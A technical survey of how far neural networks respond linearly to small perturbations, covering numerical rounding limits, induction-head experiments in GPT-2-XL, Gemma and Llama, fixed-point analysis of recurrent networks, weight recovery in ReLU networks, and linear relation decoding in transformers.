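If an experimenter multiplies an activation by 1 + ε and stores the result in bfloat16, a component changes only if the perturbation moves it by more than half the spacing between neighboring representable values. Below an ε of about 0.2%, every component rounds back to its old value, and between 0.2% and 0.4% only some of them change. If the program also stores the factor 1 + ε in bfloat16, any ε below about 0.4% has no effect, because the factor rounds to 1. A plot of the response then begins with a flat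 stretch caused by rounding rather than by the network.

Adding a vector is somewhat safer, because representable numbers are closer together near small components and part of the perturbation survives rounding. But rounding the sum introduces an error of about 0.15% of the activation's length, and later layers round again. To keep this first rounding error below a tenth of the perturbation, ε must be at least 0.015. A single RMSNorm step departs from linearity by 10% at ε = 0.20, so the usable range spans about a factor of 13. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic, where the spacing just above 1 is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, lowers the bottom of this range by more than four orders of magnitude.

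## The view that language models have a wide linear range

Luick measured the linear range of whole trained models in November 2024, which analysis of individual steps cannot give. Luick's main aim was to find where in a language model the ability to continue a repeated sequence arises. In three models, the response to a change in one token kept the same shape as the strength of the change varied by a factor of 60. This is the most direct evidence for the view that language models have a wide linear range.

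### Weakening one token

Luick multiplies the vector of a single token at the transformer's input by 1 − ε and leaves every other token's vector unchanged. At ε = 0.05, the vector keeps its direction but loses 5% of its length. Luick then compares the model's residual stream with that of an unperturbed run at every later position, after every attention and MLP sublayer. Earlier positions don't change because attention in these models uses only the current and preceding positions.

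If x is the token's vector and J is the Jacobian from x to some later state, the response of that state is −εJx to first order. This response measures how strongly the later state depends on the token, but only along the token's own vector. Repeating the measurement at successive layers shows which positions have come to depend on which others, and Luick uses this to follow how correlations between tokens build up.

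Luick tracks the length of the difference Δ between the two runs, 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two states, and the alignment of Δ with the unperturbed state (the cosine of the angle between them). In the linear-response regime, doubling ε should double the length, quadruple 1 minus the cosine similarity, and leave the alignment unchanged.

The inputs are blocks of 64 random tokens, repeated, in batches of 32 sequences. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning to exploit, so the only thing that helps a model predict the next token is the repetition itself. The models differ in size, age and design:

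| Model | Developer | Layers | Components in the residual stream | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | OpenAI | 48 | 1,600 | LayerNorm |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | 26 | 2,304 | RMSNorm |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 28 | 3,072 | RMSNorm |

(The study's appendix lists the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.)

### The collapse of the curves

For each strength ε, Luick obtains a curve of the response at each later position. After rescaling, the curves for strengths from 0.005 to 0.3 collapse onto one another. Below about 0.1, the length of the difference is also proportional to ε, and 1 minus the cosine similarity is proportional to ε², as expected. Between ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, the length therefore grows by a factor of 20 and the cosine measure by a factor of 400. Luick finds the same scaling in all three models for strengths from 0.0005 to 0.05 and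 calls the regime universal.

Taylor's theorem guarantees these exponents for small enough ε, so the interesting part of the result is how large ε can get before they stop holding. If the linear range extends to about a tenth of the vector's length, an experimenter doesn't have to search for a special perturbation strength, because strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 all give the same pattern. Three models with different normalisation, activation functions and training data agree, so the wide range is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

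A collapse of averaged curves is weaker evidence about any single input, though. Suppose at some strength half the sequences in a batch respond 20% more than the linear prediction and the other half 20% less. Their average would still look proportional. The spread of the ratio across individual sequences and positions would show how common such deviations are.

The agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems. Luick finds that Δ is nearly perpendicular to the unperturbed state at the later position, which x now denotes, with an absolute cosine below 0.1. At least 99% of the squared length of Δ is therefore perpendicular to x, and 1 minus the cosine similarity is very nearly ½(‖Δ‖/‖x‖)². So if the length of Δ scales with an exponent of 1, this metric scales with an exponent of 2.

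Results at the lowest strengths depend on numerical precision. In bfloat16, a perturbation of 0.0005 would round away. In float16, a 16-bit format with eleven significant binary digits, rounding errors would be roughly a quarter to a half as large as the perturbation. Luick doesn't state the precision used, but clean scaling down to 0.0005 would require something like 32-bit arithmetic. Even that is barely enough for the cosine measure. When a state changes by 0.05% of its length, its cosine similarity changes by about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, or two steps of a 32-bit number just below 1, and most later positions respond less than that. At these strengths, the lengths are therefore more reliable evidence than the cosine measure.

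### Why the response peaks 63 positions later

Induction is the continuation of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, a model doing induction predicts B. Singh, Chan and Saxe say that the attention heads responsible, called induction heads, perform a match-and-copy operation. They add that in large transformers these heads emerge around the same time as an abrupt change in the training loss, which makes induction a leading candidate for how models learn from examples in their prompt.

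In the standard account, two attention heads in different layers work together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position that holds B also carries the information "the previous token was A". When A appears again, the later head attends to the position that carries this information and copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

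Take a block of four tokens and repeat it: A B C D A B C D. Now weaken the first B, at position 2. The model uses that B when it has to predict what follows the second A, at position 5. The response therefore appears three positions after the perturbation, one fewer than the length of the block. With a block of 64 tokens it appears after 63. At an offset of 64 the model is reading the second B itself, and the useful information for predicting what comes next sits at the first C. (Weakening the very first token of the block should produce no such peak. The position 63 places later holds the block's last token, which has not appeared before, so there is nothing to match.)

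The second B could also respond to the first in other ways. To find C, the later head has to match the second B against a label at C's position that came from the first B. Weakening the first B may alter that label and so change the attention score. But a head with a secure match is saturated, so it responds much less to a small change in a score than to a small change in the vector it copies. Small perturbations should therefore produce a larger response to the copied content, at 63, than to the label, at 64. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would also produce a response at 64. If the peak moves from 64 to 63 with depth, the earlier layers are recognising a repeated token and the later layers are predicting its successor.

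Luick finds the induction signature in the residual stream of all three models. It emerges gradually within their intermediate layers, with jumps at particular layers. Luick separates the contributions of attention and MLP sublayers to locate the parts of the model that produce it. Only attention can carry a perturbation from one position to another, so if an MLP accounts for a share of the response at an offset of 63, it must have amplified or transformed something that attention had already brought there. Measuring each sublayer's share by the length of its change can be misleading. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to the difference and the MLP adds the opposite vector, each appears to contribute half, yet the difference is zero. Projecting each sublayer's change onto the total difference avoids this problem, because the projections add up to the length of that difference.

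The shape of the peak depends on which heads a model has. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and inspected the induction heads in layer 15. One head attended most to the most recent repetition, another to the first, and a third roughly equally to all of them. A fourth attended to the token after each past occurrence of the current token and to other tokens around that occurrence. Such a head would widen Luick's peak to neighbouring offsets such as 64 and 65, so a broad peak does not necessarily mean the model copies inaccurately. Differences in which repetition a head attends to would be visible only if the random block appeared at least three times.

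A peak at the right offset is good evidence that information about the first B reaches the second A. It doesn't show that the model needs this information to predict B, or which heads carry it. To show either, an experimenter would have to disable the candidate heads and check that both the peak and the correct prediction disappear.

### A response that normalisation should prevent

In all three models, the first attention sublayer receives a normalised copy of the token's vector. Normalisation cancels changes of length, so multiplying the vector by 1 − ε leaves its queries, keys and values in that sublayer unchanged. No other position should therefore respond there, but Luick shows a response at other positions.

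The small constant inside the normalisation step is one possible cause. RMSNorm actually divides by √(m + c), where m is the mean square of the vector's components and c is a constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the vector by 1 − ε then changes the normalised output by a fraction of about

−ε · c / (m + c)

If c is 10⁻⁵ and the components have a root mean square of 0.02, m is 0.0004 and the fraction is 0.024ε, so weakening the token by 5% shrinks the normalised vector by 0.12%, which is small but easy to measure. If c is 10⁻⁶ and the root mean square is 1, the same weakening shrinks the vector by 5 parts in 100 million, about the size of 32-bit rounding error. The effect could therefore be measurable in one model and negligible in another, and Luick does not give the constants. Because the effect is also proportional to ε, the collapse of the curves can't rule it out.

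Rounding can also turn a pure rescaling into a slight change of direction, because each component is rounded separately. As ε shrinks, this response would stay roughly the same size, so a plot against ε would distinguish it from the effect of the constant. If Luick worked in 32-bit arithmetic, as the scaling at 0.0005 suggests, rounding would produce only a tiny response. But the heat map normalises each row separately, so a row with a maximum of 10⁻⁷ can look as bright as one with a maximum of 1, and an observer could mistake rounding error for early communication between tokens.

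Another possible explanation applies to GPT-2-XL, which adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Scaling the sum changes only its length, but scaling the embedding before the addition also changes the sum's direction, and the first attention sublayer could respond to that change. Gemma and Llama have no such position vectors, so this would not explain a response in them.

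A simple experiment could separate these causes. Multiplying the token's vector by ½ instead of 0.95 would remove the rounding, because halving a number is exact in binary arithmetic. Any remaining response would have to come from the constant, and should disappear when the constant is set to zero. Until someone runs this experiment or publishes the unnormalised values, the origin of the first-layer response is unresolved, and the response is not evidence that these models exchange information about the token in their first attention sublayer.

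### How strong the perturbation really is

The same property of normalisation affects the width of the linear range, because a nominal ε of 0.1 may be a much weaker disturbance to the layers above. The perturbation reaches those layers only through the residual connection. The first attention sublayer's output at the perturbed position, a, stays the same, so the stream there changes from x + a to (1 − ε)x + a. Its direction changes because x is now shorter relative to a. *Chaos in reason* describes the general principle that the residual path preserves exactly the component of a perturbation that normalisation removes from the sublayer's input.

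Suppose a is perpendicular to x and r times as long. To first order, the stream turns by εr/(1 + r²) radians, which is about a tenth of ε for r = 0.1 and at most half of ε for any r. At ε = 0.1, the first MLP's input therefore rotates by at most 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Later sublayers add more vectors to the stream, and the missing piece of x then has more effect on the stream's direction, so the effective strength changes with depth.

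The exact angle also suggests why the exponents hold only below about ε = 0.1, while the collapse extends to ε = 0.3. For r = 0.1, the rotation exceeds the linear prediction by 11% at ε = 0.1 and by about 42% at ε = 0.3. For r = 1, the excess is 5% and 16%. If most of the nonlinearity arises at this one place, it multiplies the whole downstream response by a common factor. The response is then no longer proportional to ε, but its relative pattern across positions stays the same. Nobody has tested this explanation. Doing so would require measuring r in the three models.

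The early response to rescaling a token's vector can also understate how much the model uses that token. The first attention sublayer may depend closely on the vector's direction and still show no response, because the experiment changes only the vector's length. Part of the gradual growth that Luick observes could therefore come from the perturbation becoming detectable as sublayers add to the stream, and the rest from the induction circuit itself. Rotating the vector slightly instead of rescaling it would separate the two effects.

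This difference between nominal and effective strength also complicates any comparison with activation plateaus, which are neighbourhoods where perturbations change later layers unusually little. This is because *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* measures plateaus by rotating an activation at an early layer, and normalisation does not cancel a rotation.

### What near-orthogonality shows

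Luick infers from the small cosine between Δ and the unperturbed state that the response occupies a subspace separate from the original representation. If so, a model could represent a perturbation without disturbing what it had already stored. But the cosine is a poor test of this claim, because two random vectors with D components have a cosine of typical size 1/√D, which is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL, 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.018 for Llama-3.2-3B. A bound of 0.1 is at least four times these values, and unrelated vectors would satisfy it more than 99.9% of the time.

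The bound doesn't even exclude a shared subspace of modest size. If all the states and differences lay in the same 400 dimensions and pointed in random directions within them, the cosines between states and differences would typically be about 0.05 in size, and about 95% would be below 0.1. To lie in a separate subspace, the differences would have to avoid every direction that the model's states commonly use, and near-orthogonality to a single vector excludes only one direction.

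Near-orthogonality also follows if the length of the state stays about the same. When x and x + Δ are equally long, expanding ‖x + Δ‖² = ‖x‖² gives

cos(Δ, x) = −‖Δ‖ / (2‖x‖)

A difference with 1% of the state's length then has a cosine of −0.005 with the state, whatever its components in other directions. Anything that keeps the stream's length roughly constant when an input changes slightly would produce the observation.

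The alignment does rule out the possibility that weakening one token merely weakens the states at later positions. At the perturbed token, Δ starts as −εx, which points exactly opposite to the original vector, so the cosine is −1. If the later states merely weakened, their cosines would also be near −1. Their cosines are near zero, so the later states change direction instead.

A proper test of the subspace claim would collect states from many inputs, find the few hundred directions that account for most of their variation, and measure what share of Δ's squared length lies in those directions. With 2,304 components and 230 directions, the share for a random vector would be about 10%. A share well below 10% across many inputs would support Luick's interpretation.

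### The limits of the study

Luick acknowledges that the study uses only random tokens, covers only three models, and offers no theory to explain the regime. Random tokens isolate induction, but they also restrict the experiment to one form of it. Wallace and Bau's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes copying one token at a time, as in Olsson and colleagues' original work on induction heads, from copying at the level of meaning, such as a whole word that spans several tokens. A random sequence contains almost no such words. In ordinary sentences, attention heads might also be nearer to a tie between two positions, where a small perturbation changes which one gets more attention and the linear range shrinks.

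As of October 2026, the experiment appears to have no published replication or direct follow-up. All three models are small by current standards, so it is unknown whether the range is as wide in a frontier model. The closest substitutes are studies that perturb other models in other ways.

### Evidence from other models

The best of these comes from *Chaos in reason*, which applies methods from the study of chaotic systems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason step by step before answering. The experiment adds small random vectors at a single token and tracks the resulting difference through the layers. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the token's own vector, so normalisation removes almost none of it, and there is little uncertainty about the perturbation's effective strength. The difference grows rapidly in the first few layers, stays level through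 the middle of the network and shrinks in the last layers. Where it is level, its size is proportional to a power of the initial perturbation's size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007.

This agrees with an exponent of 1, in a model and for a type of perturbation that Luick did not test. The layer-by-layer analysis gave qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The fit supports proportionality over the strengths tested, but it does not show where the error passes 10%. At the lower end, the power law flattened to a floor of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the spacing of float16 numbers between 0.5 and 1.

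The same work also shows that a wide linear range in one run of the model doesn't carry over to the text it writes. A language model writes by choosing a token, appending it to the input and running again. After a slight perturbation, the original and perturbed versions usually choose the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states may even shrink. At some step the perturbation leads to a different token, and from there the two texts diverge quickly. Even if the logits respond in exact proportion to ε throughout, the choice of the highest one has no linear range, because it stays the same until two logits cross and then switches to a different token.

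Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez come closest to Luick in studying both linearity and repetition. At the last token of a prompt, after layer 7 of a GPT-2-style model, they find that errors in proportionality and additivity stay mostly below 20% within a bounded range of perturbation strengths and rise beyond it. They then perturb many positions in turn and map the response at later ones. A prompt that repeats a fact about a capital city produces a response pattern with the same period as the prompt, which fits Luick's finding and extends it from random tokens to English. The periodicity alone does not establish induction, because a head that attends to earlier copies of the same token would also produce it. For induction, the peak would have to fall one position short of the period.

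Research on pruning, the removal of weights to make a model smaller, has produced a result that seems to contradict a wide linear range. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the output of one layer of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and track the resulting difference in activations as a fraction of the activations' length. When the noise is 1% of that length and enters in the middle or late layers, the relative difference shrinks with depth. When the noise is 0.01%, the relative difference grows with depth, whichever layer it enters. If the response were linear, the two curves would differ only by a factor of 100. Jing and colleagues conclude that the network amplifies small perturbations and absorbs large ones through its nonlinear steps. If they are right, the linear range at these sites ends between 0.0001 and 0.01, far below Luick's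 0.1.

However, their experiments use float16, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1%. A perturbation of 0.01% is therefore five to ten times smaller than the spacing for a typical component. After rounding, two runs that differ by so little have the same value at most components and differ by a full step at the others. If every component differs by 0.01% and the spacing is 0.05%, a single rounding raises the root-mean-square difference to about 0.022%, and every later layer rounds again. One would therefore expect the difference to grow with depth even in a network that absorbs perturbations of all sizes.

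A fixed amount of rounding noise can produce a smooth transition between the two behaviours, so the smoothness does not rule out numerical artefacts, contrary to what Jing and colleagues argue. Suppose the network halves every perturbation and rounding adds independent noise of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A perturbation of 10⁻⁴ then appears to triple, one of 10⁻³ appears to shrink to 58% of its size, and one of 10⁻² appears to shrink to 50%. The floor in *Chaos in reason*, also in float16, is about the size this explanation requires.

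Rounding can't explain the shrinking at 1%, where the perturbation is at least ten times larger than the spacing. The shrinking probably comes from the network itself, but a linear response could produce it if its gain, relative to the growing residual stream, is below 1. Repeating the sweep in 32-bit arithmetic would test whether rounding causes the growth at 0.01%. If the growth disappears, the measurements are consistent with a wide linear range. If it persists, the range in the middle of LLaMA-2-7B is much narrower than Luick's results at the input suggest.

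## The view that derivatives reveal structure: recurrent and ReLU networks

A derivative can be useful even if the linear range around it is narrow. Predicting the effect of a large intervention requires a wide range, but working out how a network operates may only require the Jacobian at a few well-chosen points. The best evidence for this view comes from recurrent networks, where researchers can compare an inferred mechanism with the network's behaviour over time, and from ReLU networks, where they can compare inferred weights with the real ones.

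### States that barely change

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a vector h, the hidden state, and at each step computes a new state F(h, x) from the old one and the current input x. The Jacobian of F with respect to h describes how one step changes a small perturbation of h, but it varies with the state. The analysis is therefore simplest at a fixed point, a state that the network maps to itself when the input is zero.

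Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for such states by numerical optimisation. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½‖F(h, 0) − h‖²

which is zero exactly at a fixed point. (Their own networks change continuously, so their q is half the squared speed of the state.) They start the search from many states that the network visits during its task. Simply running the network would lead only to stable fixed points, which all nearby states approach. Minimising q also finds saddles, which nearby states approach along some directions and leave along others.

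The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. Linearisation works there only if a perturbation is large enough for its first-order effect to exceed the remaining drift, and small enough for that effect to exceed the second-order term. A true fixed point has no drift, so the perturbation can be arbitrarily small.

At each point, Sussillo and Barak compute the Jacobian's eigenvectors, the directions that it scales without turning. In a network that updates in steps, a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is λᵏ times as large after k steps. The time it takes to shrink to 1/e of its initial size, or 37%, is

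τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

For λ = 0.99, τ is 99.5 steps, and for λ = 0.9 it is 9.5. At λ = 1, the displacement never fades. Estimates of long memory times are sensitive to small errors in λ, because changing λ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles τ. In a continuous-time network, displacements grow or shrink as e^(μt), so the eigenvalue for perfect memory is μ = 0.

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on networks trained for simple tasks. One network, with 1,000 units, had to store three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points: eight stable ones that matched the eight possible memories, 16 saddles with one unstable direction, and two with four unstable directions. To find out whether the saddles mattered, they gradually raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong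 enough to send it to a different memory. A pulse must therefore pass a threshold to change the stored bit, even though a linear model describes the motion near each fixed point.

Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each wave, the network's state looped around a fixed point, where the derivative had an unstable eigenvalue whose imaginary part closely matched the wave's frequency. Along these loops the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one. The quadratic term could therefore be as much as half the linear term, far above a 10% tolerance, so a derivative can identify a mechanism outside the linear range as defined here.

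A network with 100 units averaged the last two input pulses, which required it to store two numbers. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, with two eigenvalues near zero at each point. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a linear model that always used the Jacobian at the nearest slow point. The linear model's mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on values of order 1, so the model was fairly good at storing pulses but poor at moving them.

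### A running total of sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to text. They trained networks to label reviews as positive or negative, using 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp and 11,855 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a plain recurrent network and three designs with learned gates that control how the state changes: the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network.

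In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a single curve. The slowest mode at these points had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had about 100. The reviews average about 175 words. If each word is one token, a displacement in the slowest mode keeps 84% of its size over an average review, while a displacement in either of the next two keeps 17%.

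Such a curve is a line attractor. A state pushed off the curve soon returns to it, but a state moved along the curve stays at its new position, which can therefore store a running total. To first order, a word x that the network reads k steps before the end changes the final state by

Σ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Bx)

where B is the Jacobian with respect to the input, and ℓₐ and rₐ are the left and right eigenvectors of mode a. The number ℓₐ · Bx measures how much the word adds to the mode, and rₐ gives the direction in which the state then moves.

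For the slowest mode, positive and negative words had values of opposite sign, and neutral words had values near zero. The direction r₁ ran along the curve of fixed points, and this curve pointed along the weights that convert the final state into a prediction. To first order, then, the network counts positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. An exception was the plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

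After one word, the linear model's prediction of the full network's next state was off by about 10% of that state's length. This test is lenient because the next state may be mostly the same as the current one. If a typical word moves the state by 10% of its length, a model that predicts no movement would do equally well. Dividing the error by the size of the movement would be a stricter test.

The errors accumulated over many words, and a classifier built from the linearised dynamics was much less accurate than the full LSTM. This is hard to avoid when an eigenvalue is near 1, because errors along the curve persist just as evidence does. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute the classifier's lower accuracy to the approximation rather than to a need for nonlinear computation.

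Accuracy figures also suggest that counting accounts for most of the networks' performance. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB it reached 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks. But counting can't explain how a network handles "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks had an additional mechanism for such phrases.

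*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this using an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses meaning for four steps. A GRU trained on the task again had a line attractor with one eigenvalue very close to 1. Near the states that follow the two modifiers, the Jacobian also had faster-decaying modes associated with the modifiers' temporary effects. Linearisation can therefore detect context if researchers linearise at the states where context matters.

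The result extends to more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into N categories typically stores its evidence on an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. N − 1 dimensions are enough because only the differences between class scores affect the decision.

Eigenvalues describe patterns across the whole hidden state and reveal little about individual units. For any invertible matrix S, describing the state by Sh instead of h changes the Jacobian from J to SJS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Networks with very different weights can therefore have identical memory times, and linearisation at a single point doesn't provide enough information to recover those weights.

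### Two units, two breaks

In a ReLU network, the missing information lies at the boundaries between linear regions. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x + 2)

| Interval | Active units | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −2 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| −2 < x < 1 | the unit with output weight 3 | 3x + 6 | 3 |
| x > 1 | both | 5x + 4 | 5 |

Measuring only at x > 1 gives a slope of 5, which could come from 2 + 3, from 4 + 1 or from a single unit. Larger networks have the same problem. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian inside a region is W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Measurements in that region can determine the product but not its factors.

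Within the linear regime, the slope gives the combined effect of the active units. The slope jumps by 3 at −2 and by 2 at 1, and each of these breaks, where the linear regime ends, shows the contribution of a single unit.

Finding a break takes only a few measurements. The values f(−1) = 3 and f(0) = 6 lie on the line 3x + 6, while f(2) = 14 and f(3) = 19 lie on 5x + 4. The lines cross at x = 1, and measuring f(1) = 9 confirms the break. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that exact measurements can recover every break and slope of a piecewise-linear function of one variable. The number of measurements is finite, but bounding it in advance requires knowing where the breaks may lie and how close together they may be.

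Measuring the output cannot detect every difference between networks' weights. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, the term 2·ReLU(x − 1) equals both 4·ReLU(0.5x − 0.5) and 0.2·ReLU(10x − 10). A unit a·ReLU(wx + b) has three parameters, but its break gives only the position −b/w and the jump in slope a|w|. Swapping the two units also leaves f unchanged. Researchers therefore call a network identifiable if its function determines its weights up to positive rescaling and permutation of units within a layer.

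The sign of the scaling factor does matter. *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains that reversing it swaps a unit's active and inactive sides, which no change to the unit's outgoing weights can undo. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a unit and its mirror image differ only by a linear function, so the break alone doesn't determine the sign. In the example, making the unit at 1 active on its left would preserve both jumps in slope but change the three slopes to −2, 1 and 3, so the slopes themselves determine the sign.

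If a network has a direct linear path from input to output, its derivatives may not distinguish a ReLU unit from its mirror image, because that path can absorb the difference between them. A unit that is always active provides such a path. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show how this happens in deeper layers, whose inputs are never negative because they come from other ReLU units. They also use a general theorem that the jumps determine a piecewise-linear function up to the addition of a linear function and a constant.

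Exact cancellations can also cause ambiguity. The ramp ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 2 + ReLU(−x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), in which both units have the opposite orientation. Such cancellations are rare enough that almost every network with one hidden layer is identifiable.

### Reading deeper layers from bends

With several inputs, a first-layer unit switches between active and inactive along a flat surface, w·x + b = 0. The surface's orientation gives the ratios between the unit's weights. Units in later layers switch along surfaces that bend, and the bends give information about the weights between layers.

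Suppose a second-layer unit u receives a first-layer unit z with weight v. The gradient of u's input is some vector g where z is inactive and g + v∇z where z is active. The boundary of u is perpendicular to this gradient, so it bends where it meets the boundary of z. In two dimensions, with g = (0, 1) and ∇z = (1, 0), the boundary of u is horizontal where z is inactive. If its slope is −½ where z is active, the gradient there points along (½, 1), so v must be ½.

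Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, consider fully connected ReLU networks in which neighbouring regions have different linear functions and the boundaries of any two connected units intersect. They prove that for almost all such networks, the boundaries determine the architecture and the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to permutation and scaling. They also prove that an algorithm can recover these networks using only their outputs. It samples long lines through input space, finds where they cross boundaries, fits a surface to the boundary at each crossing and then follows the surfaces to where they bend.

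In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Rolnick and Körding tested untrained networks as well as networks trained on MNIST or on 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. They describe the accuracy as extremely high and plot the relative error in the weights after scaling each unit's weight vector to length 1. The algorithm sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of second-layer weights.

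These results are strong evidence that the method works on small networks, because its output is checked against the true weights rather than against a plausible explanation. The proof covers any depth, but the experiments reached only two layers. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

### How far recovery extends

For a long time, later methods could not recover layers beyond the third hidden layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) traced the failures to two causes. The systems of equations contained too little information, and the methods wrongly assigned breaks from deeper layers to the layer under study. Their improved method recovered most of two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10.

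For the MNIST network, they recovered 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output within the region of inputs they studied. The first layer raises this figure because it holds 93% of all the network's weights and is the easiest to recover. In layers five to eight, the share was between 85% and 93%. The missing weights had no effect on the output for only about 75% of random inputs, and on about that share of inputs the recovered network's relative error was at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. With 16 units per layer, the full procedure stopped at the seventh layer.

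The procedure also needed many queries. For the MNIST network, which has about 6,800 parameters, it used roughly 300 million, or 44,000 per parameter. It required a known architecture, freely chosen inputs and raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Even at that precision, rounding errors were the main obstacle to applying the procedure to deeper networks.

Some weights were missing for a different reason. If an earlier unit is inactive at every break of a later unit, those breaks contain no information about the weight between the two. Liu and colleagues found that increasing the number of breaks they used from 3,000 to 6,000 did not reduce the number of these weights. The two units may still be active together elsewhere, and there the weight changes the output and its slopes. A method that also used those slopes might recover the weight.

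Other weights have no effect on the output at all. Add a second layer to the earlier example, with a unit

ReLU(v·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2) + 1)

When x is above 1, the input to this unit is v(x − 1) − x − 1, which is negative for every v up to 1. When x is 1 or less, v multiplies zero. No measurement of the output could therefore distinguish v = −5 from v = 0.9, because both give the same function.

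In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no ambiguities beyond permutation and scaling. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a similar result for networks whose layers never get wider. But other settings, also with positive volume, do have these further ambiguities. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the probability of having no further ambiguities falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as width and input dimension increase together.

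Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking layers separately does not establish that a network is identifiable. Matching outputs does not show that the weights have been recovered, since two networks with different weights can agree on every input. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), which adapts slope measurements to Leaky ReLU units, therefore reports agreement between outputs separately from recovery of the weights. Several stages of its procedure use gradients, hidden activations or true weights from earlier layers, so its results do not show what can be learned from outputs alone.

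A unit with a smooth activation function changes the slope gradually, without a break. As x passes the threshold of a unit a·GELU(wx + b), the slope changes by a|w| in total, as it would for ReLU, but over a zone whose width is proportional to 1/|w|. In principle, |w| can be calculated from the width, and a from |w| and the total change, so unlike in a ReLU unit, the weights cannot be rescaled without changing the output. For networks built from tanh units, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the output determines the architecture and weights up to trivial changes.

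In practice, smoothness makes recovery harder. An experimenter has to measure how the slope changes, which requires more precision than measuring the slope itself. The zones of different units can also overlap. In a layer with thousands of GELU units, a line through activation space may cross many zones at once, in which case the measured curvature is again only a sum over units.

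## The view that derivatives reveal structure: language models

Researchers who study language models through derivatives replace a large part of the model with a matrix of derivatives and measure how well the matrix approximates that part. This is a more modest aim than recovering all the model's weights from its outputs, which Rolnick and Körding's method does for small ReLU networks but no known method does for language models.

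### From a subject to its attribute

After the words "Miles Davis plays the", a language model continues with "trumpet". By the middle layers, the residual stream at the last token of the name already contains facts about Davis, and later layers carry the relevant one to the end of the prompt. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix can stand in for those later layers. Let s be the stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and F(s) the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next token. For eight subjects sᵢ of one relation, such as "plays the instrument", they compute the Jacobian Jᵢ of F at sᵢ and average:

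W = mean(Jᵢ)  and  b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The predicted final state for a new subject s is βWs + b, where β is a constant set once per model. With β = 1, the prediction is the average of eight first-order Taylor expansions.

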